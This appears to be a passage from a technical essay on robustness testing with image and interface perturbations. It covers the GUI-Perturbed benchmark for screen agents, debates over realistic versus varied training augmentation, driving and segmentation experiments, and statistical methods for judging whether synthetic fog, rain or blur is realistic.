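Wikipedia's public edit history records errors that the first writer missed, but only those that another editor noticed. People also write encyclopaedia articles more carefully than chat messages. A better source for a chatbot would be a sample of its own users' messages, collected with their consent and with names and numbers removed. Annotators could mark the errors, and the engineer could then compare the model's answers to the original and corrected versions.

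### GUI-Perturbed

A screen-operating agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns an action such as a click at a certain point. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, test whether the click lands on the right button, link or text field. They start from archived web pages that a browser can redraw, so they can change the page itself instead of distorting its picture. Each of 390 steps comes in four versions:

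- the original page
- a page with a random visual style and shuffled elements
- the page at 70% zoom
- the page with smaller text

Every version of a page has a direct instruction that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that gives its position ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Wang and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models that share a base, each with and without written reasoning before the click. This gives 4,680 comparisons between an original page and a changed version.

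They report two measures. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right among n comparisons, then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net loss = (b − c) / n

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 |
| New style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 |

A new style changed the outcome of one click in seven, although the net loss was small. Those changes would bother someone whose agent did a task correctly before a redesign and failed at it afterwards.

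The wording of the instruction affected accuracy far more than changes to the screen did. On the original pages, relational instructions lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5. The last two models swap ranks, so on these figures Qwen2.5-VL is the better choice only if relational instructions make up more than about 29% of users' instructions.

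### Separating kinds of failure

The page and the instruction vary independently, so an engineer can see which change caused a failure. The model's written reasoning shows that in some failures it named the right element and then clicked somewhere else, and in others it confused left with right. One model, asked to click on the "First Name" text box, clicked the label instead of the box below it. In another case, a model missed a target it could otherwise have found because its reasoning was misleading.

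The cause of the zoom failures is less certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise where elements appear at one scale, and they saw some clicks land where the target had been on the original page. But zooming out also makes the target smaller. A click 12 pixels above the centre of a 30-pixel-high button hits it, but misses if the button shrinks to 21 pixels. Shrinking the text alone had little effect, so unreadable labels are an unlikely explanation, but the clicks may simply be inaccurate. Scoring the zoomed pages with clickable areas of the original size would help to distinguish inaccuracy from memorisation.

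### Fine-tuning on real and synthetic screens

Wang and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5 further on about 25,000 examples, either from five existing datasets or from their own perturbed pages. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small number of added parameters, here 0.042% of the total. The table shows accuracy on the original pages, averaged over both kinds of instruction, and the points lost at 70% zoom.

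| Training | Accuracy | Loss at 70% zoom, direct | Loss at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Real examples | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Perturbed pages | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Neither set helped. The drop of 0.4 points is about six answers out of 1,560, so it might be due to chance. The differences between the two sets are at most 0.4 points on any of the changes, too small to support Wang and colleagues' claim that the sets harmed the model in different ways, with the perturbed pages causing larger drops on the changes they contained. A run with three passes over the perturbed pages lowered accuracy more clearly, to 61.4%.

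The researchers suspect the training method rather than the data. GTA1, which builds on UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks, is much better at relational instructions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether training examples need to be realistic, because the tested method didn't benefit even from real ones.

### How real interfaces vary

Some of the changes in GUI-Perturbed occur in real use. Browsers offer 70% zoom, and people change their font size. The random styles are less convincing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pages look unlike any real website. They accept this because an odd colour scheme can still show that a model relies on colour. That justifies keeping such pages in a diagnostic test, but not counting them in an estimate of failures in use.

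Real interfaces also change in ways that the four versions leave out. Pop-ups cover buttons, pages load slowly, and a redesign may move a button, rename it and add a menu at once. Such changes cluster in time. A redesign affects every visit to the site from the day it launches, so an agent that can't cope with it will fail the task every time. Randomly perturbed pages would spread the same number of failures over many sites. Conversely, an agent that runs in its own browser may never encounter an unusual zoom setting, because its operator controls the zoom.

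Public web archives hold successive versions of many pages, so an engineer could use them to test an agent on real redesigns. The archives don't cover pages behind a login, such as email, banking and office software. Screenshots of agents' real sessions would cover these, but they show messages, account balances and customers' names. Blacking out the text protects people but also removes the labels that the agent needs. A company could instead rebuild its main screens with invented customers. It could log only the window size, zoom, loading time and pop-ups from real sessions, and use these logs to decide how often each condition should appear in the test.

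## Must perturbations used in training be realistic?

A perturbation used in training only has to make the component better at handling real degradation, and an unrealistic one might do that just as well as a realistic one. In a test, however, the score will be wrong unless the perturbation causes the same errors as real degradation.

Engineers disagree about how realistic training perturbations need to be. Some think augmentation should match the conditions of use, so a pedestrian detector for a foggy valley should train on fog of the densities that occur there. Others think a wide variety of perturbations is enough, even if none looks like the valley's fog. Variety stops the detector from relying on fragile features, such as the fine texture of a coat, which almost any degradation destroys.

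### How each could work

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on the training data. With augmentation, this average is roughly Σ q(s) · e(s), while the engineer wants to reduce Σ p(s) · r(s). The two sums are equal if the perturbations and their frequencies match those the network will meet in use. Otherwise, the network may learn to handle conditions that never occur in use and neglect those that do.

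Some older image-classification results fit this account. *Degradation-based augmented training for robust individual animal re-identification* (Polychronou, Adam and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which accuracy was highest when training and test images had the same type and strength of degradation. Networks handled blur strengths between those in their training data but performed poorly on stronger blur.

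*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal argument for variety. It treats an image o(x, e) as the product of relevant properties x, such as where a pedestrian stands, and irrelevant ones e, such as the lighting. Training minimises

average over x and e of loss(o(x, e), y)

where y is the correct label. If e varies independently of x and has no effect on y, it carries no information about the answer, so training encourages the network to ignore it. For example, a detector that sees each pedestrian both sharp and blurred has a reason to use the person's outline instead of the texture of their coat. The argument only covers properties that vary during training. Random blur gives the network no practice with glare.

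### Domain randomisation and AugMix

Much of the case for training on varied perturbations comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them up among other objects. They reasoned that, with enough variation in the simulator, the real world may be just another variation to the network.

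Realism was still relevant. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it. The random variation then only has to cover the remaining differences. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes data augmentation as very similar to domain randomisation, but limited to changes made after the image exists. For example, augmentation can darken a pedestrian but can't move the street lamp and recalculate the shadows.

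*AugMix* (2019) applies the idea of variety to ordinary photographs. It aims to stop networks from memorising fixed augmentations, which would leave them no better at handling new ones. It passes each image through several chains of randomly chosen operations, such as rotation and posterising (reducing the number of colours), and blends the results. A single long chain can quickly ruin an image, and blending reduces that risk.

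Training also penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same image. For three versions with class probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = [KL(p₁ ‖ m) + KL(p₂ ‖ m) + KL(p₃ ‖ m)] / 3

where m is the average of the three and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 in two versions and 0.3 in the third, the penalty is 0.19. It is zero only if all three answers agree.

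### Fine-tuning a real car

To test training with varied perturbations, Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned the steering network from their road experiments. The training set combined the original images with one copy of each, altered by a randomly chosen perturbation and severity. They then drove the original and fine-tuned networks along the full street three times each in every condition, alternating between them so that both ran in similar weather.

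| Condition | Original, runs completed | Fine-tuned, runs completed | Original, average deviation | Fine-tuned, average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 | 1.34 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 | 1.47 |

The deviation is the car's sideways distance from its normal path, apparently in metres.

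In the four adverse conditions, the fine-tuned network completed all twelve runs and the original completed one. Three runs behind the same mud aren't independent, so the strength of this evidence lies between two figures. If all the runs were independent and the networks equally good, a result would favour the fine-tuned network this strongly about five times in a million. Counting each condition once, and ignoring the size of the differences, the fine-tuned network would come out ahead in all four by chance one time in 16. Twelve successes are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, so they don't show that the car is safe in these conditions.

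Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that diverse perturbations can improve robustness without physically accurate modelling. Their drives support that conclusion for this car on this street. The drives don't show that accuracy makes no difference, because the team didn't train a network on realistic perturbations for comparison. Their network already completed all twelve runs, so a comparison would need harder conditions or a finer measure, such as deviation from the path.

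The fine-tuned network also had about twice as many training images. The extra images showed no new scenes, but they did add training. A fair control would give the original network the same amount of extra training on clean images. That probably wouldn't teach it to steer past mud, but it might explain the smaller deviation in normal conditions.

The perturbations were also closer to the real conditions than the word "simple" suggests. They included synthetic raindrops, sun glare and "splatter", which adds dark patches to the image. If the software chose all 41 camera perturbations equally often, each of these effects appeared in about 5,700 training images. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes the software library that produced them. The library can imitate droplets that cling to the lens and slide down it, and it takes effects such as glare from video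 clips.

The severities in the library have no physical basis. For most perturbations, three people raised the strength until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive, and set the maximum just below that point. Even so, three of the four adverse conditions roughly resembled perturbations in the training data. The exception was wet ground, the only adverse condition in which the original network finished a run. The drives therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the variety of the perturbations and how much from their rough resemblance to the test conditions. Fine-tuning again without raindrops, glare and splatter, then repeating the drives, would help separate the two effects.

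Every test run took place on the street used for training. The parked cars changed between training in autumn and testing in winter, but the curves and buildings did not. The network may have learned from the perturbed copies to recognise a particular bend from whatever part of the image remained visible, which wouldn't help on another street.

### The study of 38 perturbations

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, used more roads, but only in simulation. They found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and tested 32, leaving out those that produced meaningless driving images, such as an upside-down road, or took too long to compute.

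In one experiment, a segmentation model trained on computer-generated streets received one more pass of training on perturbed images, all at maximum severity. It was then tested on a different street in rendered weather. The table shows mean intersection over union, in per cent.

| Weather | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 66.3 | 71.8 | 5.5 |
| Morning | 66.7 | 70.9 | 4.2 |
| Overcast | 66.9 | 70.7 | 3.8 |
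| Sunset | 68.5 | 74.8 | 6.3 |
| Fog | 36.5 | 52.0 | 15.5 |
| Rain | 38.5 | 65.0 | 26.5 |

The perturbed images came from a street that the model hadn't trained on, and the study has no control model trained on clean images of that street. The gain in clear weather gives a rough idea of how much the new street and extra training helped. Subtracting it leaves a gain of about 10 points in fog, 21 in rain and almost nothing in the other conditions.

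The rain result supports using varied perturbations in training. The 32 perturbations included fog but not rain, yet the model improved more in rain than in fog. The rendered rain may still share some effects, such as low contrast, with those perturbations.

In a second experiment, a steering network was trained further under the perturbations on two new simulated roads. Its failures on 15 test roads fell from 12 to 6 in fog, from 8 to 3 in rain and from 9 to 3 in snow, compared with 5 to 3 in clear weather. The largest reported gain, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably a misprint, because the same table lists 7 failures before the extra training, which would be a success rate of 53%. Steering became less steady in most conditions, and the measure of unsteadiness more than doubled in clear weather.

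Both experiments used weather rendered by a graphics engine, and according to the study, the gains may not carry over to real roads. The experiments show that a component can learn to handle one kind of artificial degradation by training on another.

### Comparisons on real degraded images

Some results on real data favour matching training perturbations to the conditions a model will face. Hahner and colleagues' lidar detectors performed better in real snow after training on simulated snow, but slightly worse after training on simulated fog. Baek and colleagues found that fine-tuning a classifier on real photographs taken at varied camera settings improved its accuracy on similar photographs, while fine-tuning with software augmentation didn't.

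Polychronou and colleagues compared several levels of realism on photographs of sea turtles, which software can identify by the scales on their faces. Experts graded 7,582 photographs for clarity and put 1,187 in the worst group because of blur, distance, distortion by the water and similar problems. The baseline network trained with ordinary geometric and colour changes. Other versions also trained on degraded copies of three kinds:

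- "Simple" copies had one type of blur, lower resolution and noise.
- "Diverse" copies had one of several types of blur or resolution loss, followed by noise and JPEG compression.
- "Diverse+" copies had blur, resolution loss, noise and compression in random order.

For another version, the researchers trained an image-translation network to make clear turtle photographs look like the worst ones, and added its output to the diverse copies.

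On the worst photographs, the diverse+ version ranked the right turtle first about 8.5 percentage points more often than the baseline, and the version with learned degradation gained about another 7 points. In a harder test, with turtles absent from training and only older photographs to match against, the learned version beat the baseline by about 20 points. The diverse versions did better than the simple one, but diverse+ had no clear advantage over diverse. More variety seems to have stopped helping at some point, while imitating the real photographs still helped.

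The 7 points may overstate the benefit of imitation, because the version with learned degradation also used a different network architecture and training loss. Polychronou and colleagues report that learned degradation also helped when they compared networks of the same general type. Their best version combined learned degradation with the diverse perturbations, so the study shows that imitation can add to the benefit of variety, but not that it can replace variety.

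Learned degradation isn't always best. Ruck and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of augmentation methods for object detection on BDD100K. Style transfer, which gives one picture the colours and textures of another, led to better detection in real adverse conditions than formulas or translation networks did. They attribute the result to style transfer's balance between realism and keeping the scene intact.

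*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) found that the effect of augmentation can depend on how much of the network is trained. Dolgov trained a network on rendered images to estimate a spacecraft's orientation, then tested it on photographs of a physical model under soft light and under a lamp that imitates harsh sunlight. To prepare the network for harsh light, the augmentation varied brightness and contrast and added blur, noise and a soft patch of glare. The table gives the average error in degrees. Random guessing would average about 126 degrees.

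| Parts that training could change | Light | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layers only | Soft | 101 | 98 |
| Output layers only | Harsh | 115 | 107 |
| Output layers and last stage of the main network | Soft | 67 | 57 |
| Output layers and last stage of the main network | Harsh | 88 | 84 |

When training could change the last stage, augmentation reduced the error under soft light by about 10 degrees in each of three repeats. Under harsh light, the error fell in two repeats and rose in the third. Dolgov attributes this difference to the augmentation's smooth changes, which resemble soft light more than they resemble hard shadows and overexposed highlights. But when training could change only the output layers, the same augmentation helped more under harsh light than under soft light in every repeat, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

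The augmented images also bore only a slight resemblance to the real photographs. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, their brightness values differed from those of the soft-light photographs by 0.63 and from those of the harsh-light ones by 0.80. Without augmentation, the differences were 0.68 and 0.83. Dolgov didn't test the obvious alternative for matching harsh light, an augmentation with hard shadows and overexposed highlights. The study used one simple network and three repeats, so it mainly shows that an engineer can guess wrong about which real condition an augmentation will help with.

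### Training on the test

Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians both under synthetic noise and in real grainy images. After training on the synthetic noise, it misses 12% under that noise and 32% in the real images. The synthetic test shows an improvement of 28 percentage points, but the improvement in real images is 8 points.

Such overlap between training and test perturbations doesn't have to be deliberate. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) introduced minimal sample distance, which measures how similar a test perturbation's effects are to those of the closest change sampled from an augmentation method. Performance on a test perturbation correlated strongly with this similarity. Recent augmentation methods lost much of their robustness when tested on perturbations chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

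This weakens one of the main arguments for variety, because much of its evidence came from ImageNet-C. A method that generates thousands of random changes has many chances to produce one close to a test perturbation, so some of its apparent benefit may come from accidental matches. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) repeats the warning that training on ImageNet-C or other augmentations can overfit a network to particular types of perturbation. It also describes ImageNet-C̄, Mintun's set of ten new perturbation types.

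Laugros and colleagues found that training on one noise protects against other noises. Engineers should therefore hold back whole groups of perturbations for testing, such as all noises or all blurs, instead of individual ones.

Training on realistic perturbations can also make testing harder. If a team trains its detector on its best simulation of the valley's fog, a good score under that simulation is no longer strong evidence of how the detector performs in real fog, so the team needs real foggy images for the test. A team with very few such images might reasonably train on varied perturbations and keep the realistic simulation for testing, even if training on it would give a slightly better detector.

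### An experiment to compare them

A direct comparison would start with one set of clean, labelled street images, say 10,000, and train a separate detector for each of these options:

- No perturbation: the clean images and a second copy of each.
- Matched: the clean images and a copy of each with fog, rain or darkness, at the severities and frequencies measured in use.
- Varied: the clean images and a copy of each with a random perturbation from a wide range, leaving out any that resemble the matched ones.

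All three detectors would get the same number of training steps and equal effort in choosing settings. The team would train each one several times, since Dolgov's harsh-light result changed direction between repeats. A fourth detector could train on real degraded images to show whether the training method can benefit from realism at all. In GUI-Perturbed, for instance, fine-tuning on real examples helped no more than fine-tuning on perturbed pages.

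The test images would show real degradation on roads absent from training, and the team would not use any of them to build the matched perturbations. The images should include fog, rain and darkness, as well as a condition that nobody prepared for, such as wildfire smoke. Matched perturbations would probably help most in the expected conditions, and varied ones in the unexpected conditions.

The test would have to be much larger than twelve drives. To reliably detect a difference between miss rates of 18% and 22%, the team would need about 1,600 pedestrians in each condition, or fewer if the detectors make similar mistakes on the same images. They would need roughly 70 to 80 runs per car to tell a car that always completes the route from one that completes it 90% of the time.

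Suppose the matched detector then misses 18% of pedestrians in the expected conditions and 28% in the unexpected ones, while the varied detector misses 22% in both. If a fraction u of the pedestrians the car meets in degraded conditions are in unexpected ones, the matched detector misses (18 + 10u)% on average. This is fewer than the varied detector misses as long as u is below 0.4.

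## How can a perturbation model be shown to be realistic?

The table lists four ways to compare synthetic fog with real fog, ordered from least to most relevant to a pedestrian detector's score.

| Test | What has to match | How synthetic fog can pass this test but fail the next |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | People believe the image shows real fog | It looks convincing but hides distant objects too little |
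| Measured statistics | Brightness, contrast, noise and similar measurements | The averages agree, but the detector reacts to a fine pattern that nobody measured |
| Internal representations | The values inside the detector as it processes the image | Most values agree, but not the few that decide whether a distant pedestrian exceeds the confidence threshold |
| Errors | How often the detector misses pedestrians, and which ones | (The match may not hold for another detector) |

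Only the comparison of errors directly measures the gap between e(s), the error under synthetic fog, and r(s), the error under real fog. The other three tests are easier to run because they don't need images with labelled pedestrians. Synthetic fog can also fail an easier test and pass a harder one. For example, the errors can still match if the fog looks artificial but the detector ignores the features that make it look that way.

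Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao prove in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) that a component gives nearly the same output for a synthetic image and a real one if their pixels differ by no more than some distance ε and the component's output barely changes for any image within ε of the synthetic one. If both conditions held, the other comparisons would be unnecessary, but the second often fails, as adversarial perturbations show. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain the saying that "photo-realistic is not real".

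### Plausibility

People's judgements of realism can mislead even when they are consistent. For example, MulTypo's typing errors looked natural to most judges but lowered a language model's scores less than real errors did.

The AI judges that Ruck and colleagues used for synthetic weather are another source of doubt. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In earlier work on general image editing, AI models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94, but Ruck and colleagues warn that this result may not apply to weather.

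Plausibility checks still help find obvious faults, such as snow falling indoors. They can't establish that fog has the right density, because people rarely know how much contrast a pedestrian should lose at 100 m.

### Measuring severity

Becker and colleagues classify each perturbation by its cause and its visible effect. They list four causes (the environment, the sensor and lens, the camera's processing and compression, and faults in data transfer) and eleven effects, including noise, blur and changes in colour. Blur can have several causes, so evidence that one kind of blur is realistic doesn't apply to the others.

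They measure strength separately, by comparing each perturbed image with its clean original in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255. A PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 levels, and 40 dB to 2.5. A lower PSNR therefore means a stronger perturbation.

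The structural similarity index compares small windows of the two images:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. SSIM is 1 for identical images, and Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM so that higher values mean more distortion.

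Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing each through a trained network and adding up the weighted squared differences between the network's internal values at several layers. The weights are fitted to people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS is 0 for identical images.

The table shows two of these measures for "Gaussian Blur" in ImageNet-C and in a package designed for research on image quality.

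| Severity | ImageNet-C, PSNR | ImageNet-C, LPIPS | Image-quality package, PSNR | Image-quality package, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 0.171 | 50.0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 0.316 | 35.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 0.402 | 27.4 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 0.462 | 24.2 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.544 | 21.3 | 0.491 |

Severity 1 in the image-quality package leaves the picture practically unchanged, and its severity 4 is about as strong as severity 2 in ImageNet-C. Even within one package, a higher severity number can mean a weaker perturbation. In ImageNet-C's elastic distortion, severity 3 (18.7 dB) is milder than severity 2 (12.8 dB).

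Becker and colleagues then applied 59 perturbations, one at a time, to 5,000 images and ran the detector YOLOv10-m on them. At the same severity number, perturbations from different packages had very different effects on detection, and ImageNet-C's generally lowered the detector's average precision more than those from the image-quality package did. Simulated camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the other two families represent poorly.

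The paper attributes the greater harm from ImageNet-C to its purpose, which is to stress a model rather than to produce evenly spaced steps in visible quality. The paper's measurements suggest another reason. Five of the 24 image-quality perturbations, including impulse noise and colour shift, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every severity, the value the paper gives to images with no measurable change. A detector would appear perfectly robust to them. JPEG compression in the same package has the opposite problem. Its PSNR is 4.9 dB at the mildest setting, compared with 28.1 dB in ImageNet-C. A PSNR of 4.9 dB corresponds to a typical error of 145 levels out of 255, which suggests a software fault rather than compression. Measuring severity before a test would catch both problems.

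Which perturbation is stronger can depend on the measure. At severity 3, ImageNet-C's fog has about 28 times the squared error of its JPEG compression, but the two have similar LPIPS values (0.311 and 0.286). SSIM is harder to compare across the two packages. At severity 5, their Gaussian blurs are similar in PSNR and LPIPS, but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other, so the software may have calculated it differently.

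None of the three measures shows whether a perturbation is realistic. Becker and colleagues present them as descriptions of a perturbation's strength, not as predictions of how hard the detector's task becomes. All three also require a clean image of exactly the same scene, which is rarely available for a real foggy photograph.

### Comparing statistics

Even when a matching real photograph exists, comparing individual pixels can give the wrong answer. *Challenges of YOLO Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain* (2023) uses PSNR and SSIM to compare simulated rain with real rain at 10, 15, 25 and 30 mm an hour. Tying the simulation to measured rainfall is a good idea, but real and simulated drops don't fall in the same places.

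When realism is measured by MSE or PSNR, an image with no rain can score better than a perfect simulation of rain. Suppose rain streaks cover 2% of a photograph and brighten those pixels by 100 levels. A perfect simulation, with the same number of identical streaks in other places, has an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 22.1 dB against the photograph. A picture of the same scene without rain scores better, with an MSE of 200 and a PSNR of 25.1 dB.

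For rain, better statistics include the number, length and brightness of streaks, because these don't depend on where each drop falls. For fog, the engineer can measure how contrast falls with distance, and for a night camera, how noise varies with brightness.

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same source. One version works as follows:

1. Measure the average brightness of every real and synthetic image, and calculate the difference between the averages of the two sets.
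2. Mix all the measurements, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the original one.

A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, is evidence that the two sources differ. Suppose real foggy images have an average brightness of 150 levels and synthetic ones 153, with a standard deviation of 20 in each set. The synthetic fog passes with 50 images in each set, where the p-value is about 0.45, but fails with 5,000 in each, where the p-value is practically zero.

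A model may therefore pass only because the engineer collected few images, or fail because of a difference too small to affect any detector. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, say 5 levels, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With 5,000 images in each set, the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 3.8 levels, so the fog passes. With 50, it runs from about −5 to 11, so the engineer needs more data.

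The test also covers only the properties the engineer measured, so simulated fog with the right average brightness can pass even if its contrast is wrong. If all the real images come from one foggy morning, they aren't independent, and the test may reject simulated fog that would be realistic on another day.

### Comparing internal representations

A network turns an image into long lists of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. Comparing features covers many properties that an engineer wouldn't think to measure. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises each set of images by the average μ and covariance Σ of its features:

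FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

The kernel inception distance (KID) uses a measure of similarity k between the features of two images:

KID = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 · average k between the sets

*A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses FID and KID to compare synthetic bad-weather images with real ones. Both metrics are close to zero if the two sets of images have the same distribution of features. The paper also checks whether each group of synthetic images is closer to real bad weather than the clear source images were. This check is a sensible minimum, but fog that is much too thin could pass it.

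FID and KID normally use a general-purpose image classifier, not the component under test. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) note that such scores agree well with human judgement but doubt that they apply directly to robot simulation. A low FID may therefore be better evidence of how plausible the images look than of what errors a detector makes on them.

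Ruck and colleagues compared their AI judges' verdicts with distances between CLIP features. For each weather condition k, they calculated the average μ and covariance Σ of the features of real images. The distance of an edited image with features x is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

which counts a difference as larger if real images rarely vary in that direction. They then subtracted the image's distance from real bad-weather images in general, to reduce the influence of features that all street scenes share.

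| Source of images | Accepted by the judges | Average CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.8% | 53.7 |
| Gemini | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| Imgaug (the better of two rule-based libraries) | 26.3% | 201.5 |
| Real photographs | 96.0% | 0.2 to 3.2 |

Both methods rank the two rule-based libraries below every editing model, but they rank different editors first. Their results differ most for night scenes. The judges accepted 95.8% of the night scenes from Qwen and Gemini, yet every editor's night images were at least 65 times as far from real night images as other real photographs were. Ruck and colleagues think that CLIP's features may depend too heavily on overall colour and brightness, and they trust the judges more. But a pedestrian detector may also depend on colour and brightness, and their study doesn't test one.

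An engineer could instead compare real and synthetic images using the detector's own features, but the distance between two images' features doesn't determine whether the detector makes the same errors on both. Suppose a detector calculates two features and reports a pedestrian if the first exceeds 0.5. A real image of a pedestrian gives (0.52, 3), so the detector finds the pedestrian. A synthetic image that gives (0.48, 3) is very close to the real one, but the detector misses the pedestrian. It finds the pedestrian in another synthetic image that is much further away, at (0.52, 8).

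### Comparing errors

To compare errors, an engineer runs the same detector, with the same confidence threshold, on real and synthetic fog. Suppose there are 400 images of each kind, with one pedestrian in each, and the detector misses 18% of pedestrians in real fog and 12% in synthetic fog. The 95% interval for the gap is

0.06 ± 1.96 · √(0.18 · 0.82 / 400 + 0.12 · 0.88 / 400) = 0.06 ± 0.049

or about 1 to 11 percentage points. The synthetic fog is probably too easy, but the test doesn't reveal by how much. If the team had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 3 points, it still wouldn't know whether the fog passes.

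Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 2,400 real and 2,400 synthetic images. Generating more synthetic images is easy but can narrow the interval only so far. With 400 real images and unlimited synthetic ones, it would still run from about 2 to 10 points.

These calculations assume independent images. If the 400 images in each set came from 40 drives with ten similar frames each, and the correlation between results within a drive were 0.2, the interval would widen to roughly −2 to 14 points and include zero.

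Matched pairs give a more precise answer. Suppose the real and synthetic images show the same 400 scenes.

| | Found in synthetic fog | Missed in synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real fog | 320 | 8 |
| Missed in real fog | 32 | 40 |

The miss rates are still 18% and 12%, but the interval for the gap narrows to between 3 and 9 points. The table also shows that the synthetic test reproduced only 40 of the 72 real misses. The 32 it failed to reproduce are more dangerous than the eight it added, because they leave the team unaware of a real weakness.

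A perturbation can also produce the same overall miss rate as real fog without being realistic. Suppose half the pedestrians are near and half are far away. In real fog, the detector misses 4% of the near ones and 32% of the far ones. Under a perturbation that ignores distance, it misses 12% and 24%. The average is 18% in both cases, although the perturbation is too harsh nearby and too mild far away. The engineer should therefore compare errors separately by distance, size and fog density.

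If the two sets come from different cameras or places, the engineer also has to subtract the gap that already exists on clear images.

Finally, the engineer needs separate images for tuning and testing. Because a team can adjust the density of its synthetic fog until the miss rate matches the 18% measured on real images, the match is evidence of realism only if it also holds on other real images. It is stronger evidence if it also holds for a second detector that was not used for tuning.

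### Judging a camera model by a detector

Exact pairs are hard to get, so Elmquist and colleagues developed a way to compare errors without them. They used a detector that finds 3.8 cm red and green cones in images from a small self-driving vehicle. They recorded real images in a laboratory and a hallway, built virtual copies of both places, and rendered images with a simulated version of the same camera.

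They scored each cone by the intersection over union of the detector's box and the correct one, which is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a missed cone. The comparison works as follows:

1. Take a cone from one dataset and cut out a patch of 120 × 120 pixels around it.
2. Find all patches in both datasets where the labelled cones have a similar arrangement. Two patches count as similar if their labelled areas overlap by at least 80%.
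3. Collect the detector's scores for the similar real cones and for the similar simulated ones.
4. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, then repeat for every cone and average the results.

The Wasserstein distance between two equal-sized sets of scores is the average absolute difference between scores at the same position after each set is sorted. Suppose the detector scores 0.4 on every simulated cone, but 0.8 on half of the real cones and 0 on the rest. Both sets average 0.4, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.4, which shows that the scores are distributed differently.

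Elmquist and colleagues trained one detector only on real laboratory images and another only on simulated ones. The detector trained on real images performed almost equally well on both kinds, so testing it in this simulation was nearly equivalent to testing it on real images. The other detector performed very differently on real images than on simulated ones. Since the simulated images were the same in both cases, whether a simulation is realistic depends on the component being tested.

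The method also reports how much of one dataset has a counterpart in the other. About 50% of cones had a counterpart when the team compared parts of the real and simulated laboratory datasets, and about 60% did when it compared two real parts or two simulated parts. For green cones, the overlap between the simulated hallway and either laboratory dataset was below 20%. With so little overlap, a small difference in scores would apply to only a few arrangements, and the crowded scenes had the fewest counterparts.

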